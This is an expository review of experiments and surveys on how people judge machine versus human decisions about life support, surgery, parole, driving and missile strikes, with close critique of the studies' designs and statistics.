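# Why public acceptance of machine decisions differs across life and death domains

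## What it means to accept a machine's decision about life and death

People often judge a choice differently when a machine makes it than when a human does, and psychologists have measured this difference for about a decade in medicine, road traffic, criminal justice and war. They mainly study machine decisions, which are choices that a computer program or robot makes itself, rather than advice that a human uses to decide. The difference depends on the decision, and sometimes there is none. A hospital patient may be glad to let a program diagnose her from an X-ray but still think it wrong for a program to decide to switch off a comatose man's ventilator.

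*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries and found that 57.6% of those who answered were positive about AI in health care. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reported that people approved less of switching off life support when a robot doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. The two studies asked different people different questions, so together they don't establish that attitudes change between diagnosis and life support. A good deal of the confusion about whether the public "accepts" machines comes from treating answers to such different questions as comparable.

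### Six measures that pass for acceptance

Researchers can ask people whether a machine should be making a certain kind of decision at all, which measures the permissibility of the decision-maker. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), had participants rate on a five-point scale whether it was appropriate for a program to make a certain kind of decision, whether the program should be the one to make it, and whether it should be forbidden from making it.

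A researcher can also measure moral approval of the decision itself. Laakasuo and colleagues told participants what the doctor had decided, then asked them on a seven-point scale whether the doctor did what was right and whether carrying out such a decision was morally wrong. Someone can believe that no program should be in charge of a hospital ward and still think that this one chose correctly, just as an employee can think that a bad manager made a good decision.

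Blame is also different, because it usually requires a harm and someone to hold responsible. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews car-crash experiments in which participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. When a partly automated car and its driver both failed, participants mostly blamed the driver. So people who place little blame on a machine do not necessarily trust it; they may have blamed a human instead. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) summarises research in which people held humans and machines to the same norms when asked how each *should* decide, but judged the two differently once each had decided.

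Polls measure support for a general idea, usually without describing a particular patient or crash. Answers may also depend on the role respondents imagine, such as whether they picture themselves inside the driverless car when asked what it should do in an emergency. Actual use is harder to observe. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues that came close, though it did not involve a life-or-death decision. Participants were offered a free stress diagnosis, and 40% enrolled when a human clinician was to perform it, compared with 26% when a computer was, with identical accuracy information.

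Bigman and Gray compared people's forced choices between a human and a machine with their ratings of each one separately. In their story, a child had a damaged spinal cord, the operation was risky and the hospital could not reach the parents. They asked 201 people whether Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp should decide about the surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% picked the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's still 75%, 72% picked it. They then gave the same story to a new group, 409 people after exclusions, each of whom read about only one decision-maker and rated how permissible it was for that decision-maker to decide. The computer scored lower than the doctor, 2.49 against 2.94 out of 5, and raising the success rate from 75% to 95% made no detectable difference.

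The same person could produce both results. Both averages are below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so many participants were uneasy about *anyone* deciding for the child without the parents. A forced choice gives them no way to express that unease. Someone who would rate both the doctor and the computer unfit can still, when made to choose, pick the one that fails less often. Seeing the two success rates side by side probably encourages that choice too, and people in the rating group never saw a direct comparison. Headlines about the two results could therefore contradict each other even if both were accurate.

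### Reading the experiments

Most of this evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a short story and ask them to rate what happens in it. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in age, politics, fear of robots and everything else, so a difference in ratings larger than chance would explain must come from the difference between the stories.

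Cohen's d measures the size of such a difference between averages, and the odds ratio measures it for yes-or-no outcomes. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers; researchers conventionally treat 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The 0.45-point gap between Dr. Jones and HealthComp, with a spread of about 1.18 points, gives a d of roughly 0.4. In the stress-test experiment, the odds of enrolling were 40 to 60 with a human and 26 to 74 with a computer. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9, where 1 would mean no difference.

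Many of the experiments vary two things at once. Suppose researchers vary who decides about a patient's life support (a human or a machine) and what the decision is (switch it off or keep it on). This "2 by 2" design gives four versions of the story. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show two possible sets of results.

| Invented pattern | Decision | Human decides | Machine decides | Gap |
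|---|---|---|---|---|
| General aversion | Switch off | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| General aversion | Keep on | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Asymmetry effect | Switch off | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Asymmetry effect | Keep on | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A main effect is the average difference one factor makes, ignoring the other. In both patterns, humans average 4.5 and machines 3.5, so the main effect of the decision-maker is one point. There is an interaction when the size of one factor's effect depends on the other factor. Under general aversion, people rate the machine one point lower whatever it decides, so there is no interaction. Under the asymmetry effect, they rate it two points lower for switching off and no lower for keeping on, so there is an interaction. Someone who reported only the averages for humans and machines would miss this difference.

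Testing only the decision to switch off would not distinguish the two patterns either, because the machine fares worse than the human in both. Laakasuo and colleagues make this criticism of a 2021 experiment by Stuart and Kneer, in which a human or a robot unknowingly polluted groundwater. They argue that without a version in which the agent did something else, nobody can tell which pattern the result fits.

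Bigman and Gray varied who ordered a missile strike and whether it succeeded, and asked whether the machine should hold the job. Participants rated the computer well below the officer whether the strike succeeded or failed. The interaction was not significant, so the data did not show that the two gaps differed, but this does not show that they were equal. Laakasuo and colleagues varied the decision about life support and asked whether it was right. They found an asymmetry effect, meaning that the gap between machine and human depended on which decision was made. The two results don't conflict, because the studies asked different questions and varied different things.

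One leading explanation for people's aversion to machine decisions is mind perception, or how far people see something as able to think and plan (agency) and to feel (experience). Researchers measure both by degree, for instance by asking how far a robot can plan or feel pain, but their scales vary. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) used 17 items covering pain, experience, agency and consciousness, and averaged them into a single score because the answers were so consistent. He also argues that if people were averse to machine decisions in general, they should be equally averse to every decision a machine makes. A robot seems no more mindless when it switches a ventilator off than when it leaves it running, so a perceived lack of mind fits general aversion more easily than it fits an asymmetry between the two decisions.

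### Why a hospital and a battlefield are hard to compare

Bigman and Gray also described an operation that fails and the child dies, and a missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children on their way to school. The gap in permissibility between human and machine decisions was d = 0.79 for the surgery and d = 1.26 for the missile. The larger gap for the missile might suggest that people mind machines more in war than in medicine.

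People may accept machine decisions more readily in some domains than in others, but these numbers can't establish it. One child dies in the first story and four in the second. The surgery story gives a 5% risk of death, while the missile story mentions only the possibility of collateral damage. The patient could also benefit from the operation, whereas the people in the missile's path could not benefit from the strike. Because the stories differ in several ways at once, we can't tell which difference affected the ratings, a problem statisticians call confounding. Random assignment protects the comparison between human and machine within each story, but not comparisons between stories, because the researchers wrote these differences into them.

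Wording alone can change the results considerably. Both of those stories called the computer "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and said the human had plenty. When Bigman and Gray repeated the missile experiment without those phrases, d fell from 1.26 to 1.03. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since new people took part, but it is about half the size of the supposed difference between war and medicine. Careful researchers also check smaller details. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a further experiment, with 302 Americans, designed partly to rule out that the word "executive" at the end of earlier stories had influenced the answers. The new version also named the human Everett, because only the AI had a name in the earlier stories.

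Intention is harder to hold constant than wording. A death is intended if it is the aim of an act or a means to that aim, and a side effect if the agent foresees or risks it while pursuing something else. The missile story contains both kinds, because the strike is meant to kill the terrorist and risks killing the children. The surgeon intends no death. Researchers can vary intention within one kind of story. Scheutz and Malle wrote a story in which a human or robot repairman uses one person as a means of saving four, to compare with an earlier story in which the one person's death was a side effect.

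Medicine draws a related distinction between passive and active euthanasia. Passive euthanasia means letting a patient die by withholding or withdrawing treatment, and active euthanasia means causing the death directly, for example with a drug. DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, points out that anyone who sees a moral difference between the two must also accept one between killing and letting die. Some writers object to calling the withdrawal of life support euthanasia at all.

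Medical and military decisions also differ in consent. Euthanasia is voluntary if the patient asks for it, non-voluntary if the patient cannot express a wish, and involuntary if it happens without the patient's request. These distinctions rest on patient autonomy, a patient's authority over their own treatment. Researchers can write hospital scenarios in which the patient has a clear wish, no wish, or a wish that the doctor overrides, and compare the ratings. They cannot vary consent this way in a missile scenario, because the target has not agreed to anything. Some of the difference between the two domains is therefore built into them, and experiments cannot remove it.

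It is safer to stay within one domain, change a single feature, and see whether the gap between how people judge humans and machines changes. Even then, comparisons across research teams remain unreliable because, as Laakasuo and colleagues admit, their field has no standard stories and no agreement on whether to rate the decision or the decision-maker.

### How much the machine decides

"Letting a machine decide" can refer to several arrangements. At the lowest level of automation, the program gives advice and a human chooses. At a middle level, the program chooses an option and a human approves or stops it. At the highest level, the system acts without further human input once someone activates it, as when an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets.

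People care a great deal about these differences. Busch and colleagues offered their patients five ways of reaching a diagnosis, and the answers, collected in 2023 from whoever was willing to fill in a form at 74 hospitals, were lopsided:

| Who makes the diagnosis | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| AI and physicians together, physicians decide | 72.9% |
| AI and physicians together, equal authority | 13.6% |
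| AI and physicians together, AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

Few patients wanted no AI at all (6.6%), and about as few wanted to give it the last word, with or without a physician involved (6.9%). *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reports that cancer patients lean the same way in most of the studies it reviews. Bigman and Gray found a similar ordering for the child's surgery, though a larger share wanted no computer involvement. Of 100 people, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor alone to decide, and 4 wanted the computer alone to decide.

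Public acceptance of machines that only advise may be less settled than it appears from these figures. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* also describes an experiment by Chen and Cui, who showed 1,762 American adults descriptions of a physician that differed only in their references to AI. Mentioning that the physician used AI assistance lowered both trust in the physician and the intention to seek care, even though the physician still made the decisions. Both scores were lowest when the physician used AI "extensively".

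## The same question asked about driving, parole, medicine and war

Bigman and Gray asked whether people think machines should make moral decisions at all, using examples from driving, parole hearings, hospitals and air strikes. Other researchers have cited their work more than 500 times, and some later experiments were designed to narrow or overturn its findings.

They recruited people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and usually paid them 30 cents each. In most studies they aimed for about 120 people per version of a story, enough to detect a medium-sized difference (d = 0.5) about 95% of the time, even after dropping people who failed a comprehension question.

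### Four settings side by side

The driving study used the least detailed scenario. Participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that either a human driver or a computer program would make them in a new car model. The scenario included no crash and no choice about whom to hit. Participants rated the permissibility of the human driver making these decisions at 4.33 out of 5, and of the program making them at 2.80. They gave these answers before driverless taxis were in ordinary use.

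For parole, participants saw a picture of either a committee or a supercomputer called CompNet. They read that parole depends on factors such as the convict's remorse, criminal history and likelihood of reoffending, and victims' emotional testimony. The committee was made up of legal and mental health experts and community members, while CompNet was a machine that government agencies used for calculations, estimates and decisions. The story therefore gave only the committee expertise specific to parole.

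In the surgery and missile stories, participants also learned what the decision-maker chose and how it turned out.

| Decision | Outcome in the story | People recruited | Machine | Human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions | None given | 242 | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Parole | None given | 241 | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child | Child dies | 240 | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
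| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die | 242 | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery on a child | Child recovers | 239 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

(The missile figure of 1.26 is the published one. The averages and spreads published with it give about 1.17.)

Much of the variation in the last column comes from how participants rated the humans, so the column doesn't rank the settings by how much people mind machines. The parole computer and the surgery computer scored almost the same when the child died, 1.80 and 1.91. The gap is still twice as large for parole, because participants thought much better of a parole committee than of a doctor who operates without the parents' consent and loses the patient. People objected least to the machine in driving, where it got its highest score in the table, yet driving also has one of the two largest gaps between human and machine.

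The scale also has a floor. A computer rated 1.7 can't fall much further, so when people already think badly of the human, the gap between the two can't grow much.

When Bigman and Gray repeated the stories with new people, the gap between the computer and the human was again larger in the missile story than in the surgery story. The computer scored 1.1 to 1.6 points below the colonel across three versions of the missile study, and 0.5 to 0.9 points below the doctor across three versions of the surgery study. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the larger gap in the missile story, but repeating the stories doesn't remove the confounding between them.

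### A good outcome helps the human just as much

Bigman and Gray tested whether people might rate machines low because they expect them to decide badly. In a missile study with 485 people, half read that the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians. This success raised the average rating from 2.37 to 3.08, and the increase did not detectably differ between the two decision-makers. Across both outcomes, the machine, CompNet, averaged 1.90 and the colonel averaged 3.53.

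Minor injuries to bystanders are not a complete success, so the researchers also wrote a version of the surgery story in which the child survives and regains control of his body. HealthComp, the hospital's computer, scored 2.71 in that version, while Dr. Jones scored 2.81 in the version where the child dies. Different people rated the two, and the wording differed slightly, but participants considered the computer that cured the child about as fit to decide as the doctor whose decision killed him.

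This doesn't fully rule out worries about error. The rating concerns who should make such decisions, and one good result is weak evidence about the next case. A stated success rate is better evidence, but it persuaded people only when they had to choose between the computer and the doctor. When they rated one at a time, a doctor with a 75% success rate scored slightly higher than a computer with a 95% rate (2.94 against 2.63), though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067).

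### Machines that seem unable to think or feel

Bigman and Gray offer mind perception as the explanation. Kant thought moral decisions required reason, and Hume thought they required feeling as well. If ordinary people agree, they should be reluctant to give such decisions to a machine that seems to reason little and feel nothing.

In the parole study, participants rated each decision-maker on six capacities related to agency, such as planning and foresight, and six related to experience, such as feeling pain, compassion or guilt. CompNet scored 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee. Participants were not told that the computer lacked feelings, so they already held that belief.

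To connect these ratings with permissibility, Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis, a way of estimating how much of an effect runs through some intermediate step. The surgery story in which the child dies shows how it works:

1. HealthComp scored 0.90 points lower than Dr. Jones on permissibility. This is the gap to explain.
2. It also scored 1.79 points lower on agency and 2.84 points lower on experience.
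3. Among people who had read about the *same* decision-maker, each extra point of perceived agency went with about 0.26 points more permissibility, holding experience constant. The figure for experience was also about 0.26.
4. Multiplying gives 0.46 points for agency (1.79 × 0.26) and 0.74 points for experience (2.84 × 0.26).

Together these come to 1.20 points, about 0.3 more than the whole gap, but that excess was too small to distinguish from zero. So after controlling for perceived mind, it made no detectable difference whether the decision-maker was a computer or a doctor.

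Perceived mind explained the gap less completely in the other stories. It accounted for about 60% of the gap for parole and roughly three quarters in the larger missile study, and the remainder was significant in both. When the surgery succeeded, agency detectably mediated the effect, but experience did not.

This supports the explanation without proving it. Bigman and Gray could randomly assign people to read about a human or a machine, but not to believe that it had a mind. In the surgery study, participants rated permissibility before mind, so someone who had just judged the computer unfit to decide may have given it a lower rating for thinking to be consistent. Or someone who had a good impression of Dr. Jones may have rated him generously on everything.

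Another problem is that almost everyone gave HealthComp the lowest possible score for experience (the average was 1.12). Its ratings varied so little that the estimate in step 3 rests mostly on ratings of the doctor. Participants who thought the doctor was more able to feel also thought he was fitter to decide, and the model applies that relationship to computers.

### Changing the mind and seeing what happens

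A better test is to change how much mind the decision-maker seems to have and see whether permissibility ratings change. Bigman and Gray did this with a human. They recruited 485 people to read about a Colonel Jones deciding on a risky drone strike, and randomly described him as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. High agency raised his permissibility rating from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience from 2.76 to 3.24. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that perceived mind affects who people think should decide. But each effect is only about half a point, while CompNet scored 1.6 points below the colonel in the larger missile study.

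The same approach did not work on a machine. In another study, 240 people heard a recording of HealthComp. For half of them it spoke in an expressive voice and said it could feel emotions, and for the other half it spoke in a flat voice and said it had none. Listeners rated the expressive version as having more capacity for experience (1.95 against 1.14), but not as significantly more permissible (2.43 against 2.29).

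The prediction may have failed, or the manipulation may have been too weak, since 1.95 is still a very low score on a scale that runs to 5, and people gave the doctor about 4. Bigman and Gray suggest a third explanation, based on a mediation analysis. It indicated that the expressive voice raised permissibility by making HealthComp seem to have more of a mind, but also lowered it in some other way, and that the two effects roughly cancelled. They think the second effect may be due to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at machines that seem nearly but not quite human.

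Laakasuo's results fit this suggestion and challenge a simple version of mind perception. He showed 624 people a picture of one of four robots or a human and asked how much mind the figure had and how moral it seemed. The most humanlike robot came close to the human in perceived mind, but people also found it the creepiest of the four robots and judged it the least moral. Seeming to have a mind evidently doesn't make a machine seem more moral if people also find it creepy.

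Most people were reassured when the computer only advised and the doctor decided. We can't infer much from this about the cause, because people might want a doctor in charge for his compassion, for his judgement, or so that there is somebody to sue.

### If a missing mind were the whole cause

The main objection to the mind-perception account is that if people disapproved of machine decisions only because machines lack minds, they should disapprove of all of them. Laakasuo points to several that they accept.

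People allow a human nurse, but not a robot nurse, to medicate a patient by force, yet they allow either to disobey an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. In a story about a rescue at sea, people judged a robot harshly for saving the two drunks who had caused the accident instead of one innocent victim, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. People also approved less of a machine than of a human when it withdrew life support, but not when it continued it.

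Bigman and Gray have a partial defence, because they claimed only that machines' lack of mind explains the aversion "in part". Their own analyses left some of the gap unexplained for parole and in the larger missile study.

The counterexamples may also be compatible with the original studies, which measured permissibility rather than what people thought of a particular decision. If people see machines as lacking minds, they could rate machine decisions as less permissible in every case, while their moral approval still depended on which choice the machine made.

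A defender might fairly say that the logic of this reply is sound, but the reply considerably narrows what mind perception can explain. Mind perception can still account for who should decide, but something else has to explain why approval drops for one choice and not for its alternative. The obvious candidates are features of the decision, such as whether it ends a life or overrides a patient's wishes.

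A defender could respond that mind matters more for some decisions than for others. Perhaps people think that ending a life requires an understanding of death but leaving a ventilator on does not. In that case, perceived mind should predict approval more strongly for decisions to end a life, a prediction researchers can check.

Bigman and Gray's data can't settle the matter. Whenever a machine in their stories made a specific choice, it chose to operate or to fire. No participant read about HealthComp declining the surgery or CompNet holding its fire. An experiment that described both choices, and asked about both permissibility and approval, would come much closer to settling it. Bigman and Gray also didn't include non-moral decisions for comparison, and they acknowledge that people may object to machines making those too.

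### Many uses, one questionnaire

Comparisons between settings are easier when people answer an identical question about each one. Two recent surveys do this for long lists of uses.

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked representative samples of Swiss adults (1,514 in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023) how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions. People were most accepting of AI for detecting fake news and setting insurance premiums, and least accepting of it for releasing prisoners, ending a patient's therapy and choosing whom to interview for a job. They found AI clearly more acceptable for medical diagnosis than for ending therapy. In 2023, men rated diagnosis 2.80 out of 5 and ending therapy 2.07, while women rated them 2.32 and 1.83.

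Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, studied a much wider range of uses with fewer people. They asked 589 American adults to rate uses of AI from a list of 100, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each person rated 12 uses, so the average for each use is based on about 70 people. Participants also marked whether they considered a use risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability.

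| Use of AI | Acceptability (1 to 7) | Called it risky | Called it unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on the launch of nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 62% |
| Deciding on the launch of conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 97% | 64% |
| Managing childbirth with a robot | 1.75 | 89% | 75% |
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% |
| Robot surgery without a doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 63% |
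| Driving a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 28% |
| Triage in an emergency department | 3.75 | 68% | 38% |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 14% |

Weapons rank last, as the missile study would suggest. Medicine is spread over most of the table, from robot childbirth at 1.75 to drug discovery at 4.89. That range is several times the distance between surgery and missiles, so it makes little sense to ask how people feel about AI "in medicine" without naming the task. Wording also affects the results, since the items on sentencing and surgery state that no human will be involved, while the item on triage doesn't specify.

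Neither survey included the same decision made by a human, so some of the dislike of an AI that ends therapy or launches missiles may be dislike of those acts, whoever performs them. The human colonel in the missile story scored only 2.97 out of 5. The rankings show which uses of AI people find acceptable, but not how much lower they rate a machine than a person making the same decision.

### What predicts acceptance

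Eriksson and colleagues predicted a use's average acceptability from the five qualities that participants had ticked. They fitted a statistical model to 99 of the uses, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions captured 91.4% of the variation between uses, compared with 69.6% when the model included only risk and benefit, so people seem to do more than weigh risks against benefits.

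Robot surgery and driverless cars illustrate the difference. Nearly everyone called both risky, yet the car scored a point and a half higher. They differed most in how many people called them unnatural (63% against 28%) and dishonest (24% against 3%). A different half of the sample rated each one, so the comparison is a little rough.

The 91.4% somewhat overstates how well the model explains acceptance. It describes average ratings for each use, and individual opinions are much noisier. The same people also ticked the qualities and rated the acceptability, so someone who disliked a use could express that dislike in both answers. To address this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the qualities as seen by people who accepted a use and by people who rejected it, giving the two groups equal weight. The model then explained 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot for five qualities. Perceived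 mind is not one of the five, so the survey can't show how it would compare with them, though "unnatural" may capture some of the same unease.

Respondents' characteristics also mattered, though less consistently. In Switzerland in 2023, women were less accepting than men of AI in diagnosis, in ending therapy and in releasing prisoners, but the sexes did not differ significantly across all seven decisions combined. People with university degrees were more accepting than people with less education. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that more educated people tended to be more accepting in several countries, while results for gender were mixed. They also found large differences between countries. In one comparison, support for AI ranged from 43% in France to 85% in India.

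Their review also found little experimental evidence. Nearly 60% of the publications relied on ordinary surveys and only about 12% on survey experiments. The United States was by far the most studied country. Respondents can be badly wrong about the technology. In one American study that Biały and colleagues describe, 88% of 264 visitors to a state fair believed that surgical robots already operated by themselves in standard practice.

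It is harder to say whether people will get used to machine decisions, because the findings seem to conflict. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22). But acceptance fell between the two Swiss surveys, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT in the interval and 45% of respondents in the second survey had tried it. The share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share wanting only humans to decide, with no AI involved, rose from 18% to 26%. Among French speakers, the share wanting only humans to decide about ending therapy rose from 30% to 56%.

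Baumann and colleagues suspect that news coverage of AI's failures contributed to the change, but two snapshots 17 months apart can't isolate a cause, and the second is now more than three years old. The American correlation between use and acceptance is no better as a forecast, because people who like AI are more likely to start using it. It doesn't mean that everyone else would become more accepting by using AI.

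## Switching off a comatose patient's life support

Unlike Bigman and Gray, Laakasuo and colleagues described both choices a machine could make. In four of their eight experiments on end-of-life care, the doctor in the story either switched off a man's life support or kept it on. They report 5,837 participants in total, but the final samples they list for the separate studies add up to 5,785.

### Andy's ventilator

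The story takes place in 2051, when machine learning lets doctors predict medical outcomes accurately. Andy has been in a coma for five years, since a traffic accident, and a mechanical ventilator keeps him alive. A doctor reviews his data and concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness. In the first two studies, the same doctor also decided whether to switch off the ventilator. Each participant read one of four versions, in which a human or robot doctor either switched it off or left it on. Because Andy can't express a wish, switching it off counts as non-voluntary passive euthanasia.

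Participants then rated six statements about the decision on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score for moral approval.

The first study had 628 English-speaking participants, recruited and paid through the research website Prolific. They approved of switching off the ventilator 0.76 points less when the robot decided than when the human did. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of gaps compatible with the data, was 0.48 to 1.04. When the doctor left the ventilator on, approval of the human and the robot did not detectably differ. The researchers repeated the study with 301 unpaid Czech-speaking volunteers, including visitors to science-fiction conventions. The gap for switching off was 0.52 points (0.14 to 0.90), and there was again no detectable gap for leaving the ventilator on. Cohen's d, estimated from the published intervals, was roughly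 0.6 in the first study and 0.4 in the second, both close to a medium effect.

The numbers fit a bonus for the human as well as they fit a penalty for the robot. The averages in the first study imply that participants rated a human's decision to switch off the ventilator about 0.9 points above a decision to leave it on, apparently because they thought switching it off was the better option. When the robot decided, the gap was only about 0.1 points.

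Laakasuo and colleagues had expected people to prefer leaving the ventilator on, but people preferred switching it off, and the robot lost approval when it did so. In their earlier work on forced medication, the robot had lost approval for the option people liked less. People therefore can't simply be punishing machines for making the worse choice.

People may not generally prefer switching off life support to continuing it. The University of Turku's press release about the study, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025), reports that they do. But in two later studies, each participant judged both endings of the story, and overall approval of the two did not detectably differ (p = 0.86 and p = 0.61).

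The table gives the gap in approval between human and machine in each study, in points on the seven-point scale. A positive number means people approved more of the human.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Gap for switching off | Gap for keeping on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 628 English speakers | Doctor, decision | 0.76 | None detected |
| 1b | 301 Czech speakers | Doctor, decision | 0.52 | None detected |
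| 2a | 285 Finnish speakers | Who advises and who decides | 0.81 (all-human against all-machine team) | Not tested |
| 2b | 401 English speakers | Who advises and who decides | 1.04 (same comparison) | Not tested |
| 3 | 1,154 English speakers | Adviser, decider, decision | 0.63 (same comparison) | None detected |
| 4 | 830 people | Doctor, way of dying (patient conscious) | 0.29, not significant | Not tested |
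| 5 | 1,089 people | Doctor, competence, decision | 0.15, not significant (both competent) | 0.47 (both competent) |
| 6 | 1,097 people | Accuracy and explainability of an AI | No human to compare | Not tested |

### A machine that only recommends

A hospital is more likely to let a program advise on life support than to let it decide, so Laakasuo and colleagues wrote a new version of the story that separates the two roles. One party reviews Andy's data and recommends switching off the ventilator, and a second party re-evaluates the recommendation and makes the decision. Participants read about a senior physician advising a junior physician, an AI advising a junior physician, or an AI advising a robot doctor, and in every case the ventilator was switched off.

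Approval fell as machines took over more of the work. The all-human team scored 0.81 points above the all-machine team among Finnish speakers and 1.04 points above it among English speakers. Based on the published comparisons, the junior physician with an AI adviser scored about 0.3 points below the all-human team in the Finnish study and 0.5 points below it in the English one. Putting a human in charge of the final decision therefore recovered roughly half of the approval lost by the all-machine team.

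The third study added a senior physician advising a robot doctor, and a second ending in which the ventilator stays on. Approval of switching the ventilator off again declined from the all-human team to the all-machine team, this time by 0.63 points, but there was no such trend in approval of keeping it on.

The evidence that the two endings differ was stronger when the machine advised (p = 0.001) than when it decided (p = 0.049). The second result is fragile. Every participant judged both endings, but the published analysis appears to treat each person's two answers as coming from different people.

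In these stories, people approved less of the decision when an AI had recommended it, even though the junior physician had looked at the case again and had the final say. Keeping a human "in the loop", as defenders of medical AI often emphasize, did not remove this difference. Surveys about general preferences can easily miss it. Nearly three quarters of the patients in Busch and colleagues' survey wanted AI and physicians to work together with the physician deciding, but they were choosing an arrangement for diagnosis, not judging a death that had followed from it. *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) describes a similar result for moral advice, where people preferred human advisers to AI ones even when both gave the same advice.

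Reversing the order might help, with a doctor deciding first and a machine then checking for mistakes. Laakasuo and colleagues didn't test this, but some evidence suggests people would prefer it. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* describes an experiment in which participants showed a stronger preference for AI when it checked compliance with moral rules than when it made moral decisions (average scores of 46.9 and 34.5). Participants who considered the checking role were also more likely to mention that an AI has no ulterior motives. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* reports that 48% of respondents favoured using AI to check doctors' judgement, while 20% opposed it, and that 71% wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI.

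It can be hard to say whether advice comes from a machine or from people. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) built a web-based program for doctors who must decide whether to continue life support. They gave 25 invented cases to 36 intensive-care specialists and trainees at two Amsterdam hospitals, who chose whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial or withdraw it. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to these choices. Age, the values of the patient or family, expected heart and lung impairment, and frailty influenced the choices most.

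A doctor enters a patient's details into the program and sees what percentage of colleagues would make each choice. In one example, only 9% would have continued. The program doesn't predict whether the patient will wake up, and Thoral and colleagues insist that it should not replace clinical judgement. Nobody seems to have asked the public whether they would see it as a machine's recommendation or as a quick poll of doctors. If they see it as a poll, the lower approval for AI advisers in Andy's story may not apply to it.

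### When the patient asks to die

Andy can't say what he wants. In the fourth study, 830 participants read about an elderly patient who is terminally ill, can't breathe properly and repeatedly tells the doctor that he wants the suffering to end. The doctor is either a human called Roger or a robot called Roger-X, and does one of four things:

- withholds treatment, so that the patient never goes on a respirator
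- puts the patient on a respirator and later withdraws it
- relieves the patient's pain with a dangerous treatment, and the patient dies as a side effect
- gives drugs in order to bring about the patient's death (medically assisted death).

In their abstract, Laakasuo and colleagues write that the gap between human and robot disappeared for active euthanasia. Their examples are a lethal injection and the removal of a respirator at the patient's demand. The press release also uses the lethal injection example.

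Their own results contradict this. Across the four treatments, people approved of the robot 0.43 points less than of the human. The gap was statistically significant for withholding treatment, the dangerous treatment and medically assisted death, but not for withdrawing the respirator, which is normally an example of *passive* euthanasia.

Even this exception is weakly supported. The gap for withdrawing the respirator was 0.29 points, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70. That interval includes both zero and 0.43, the gap for the other treatments, so withdrawal could have no gap or the same gap as the others. To conclude that withdrawal is different, the researchers needed a significant interaction between the decision-maker and the treatment, and they did not find one.

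Comparing the new patient with Andy still doesn't establish the claim. The gap of 0.29 is smaller than the 0.76 in the first study, but a rough calculation from the published intervals gives p ≈ 0.06 for the difference. The Czech gap of 0.52 is even closer to 0.29. The two patients also differ in much more than consciousness, since the new patient is old, dying and struggling to breathe.

Laakasuo and colleagues also suggest that people especially dislike a robot that gives lethal drugs. Medically assisted death scored 0.35 points below the other treatments when the robot carried it out, a statistically significant difference. It scored 0.23 points below them when the human did, which was not significant. But the two differences are only 0.12 points apart, so this is poor evidence that people judge the robot differently from the human.

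The researchers also changed their measure after seeing the data. With all six statements, the type of treatment had no significant effect on approval (p = 0.08). Responses to one statement, that the doctor did what was best for the patient, followed a different pattern from the rest, for reasons the researchers could not explain. After they dropped it, the effect of treatment became significant (p = 0.02). The overall gap between human and robot appeared with or without that statement.

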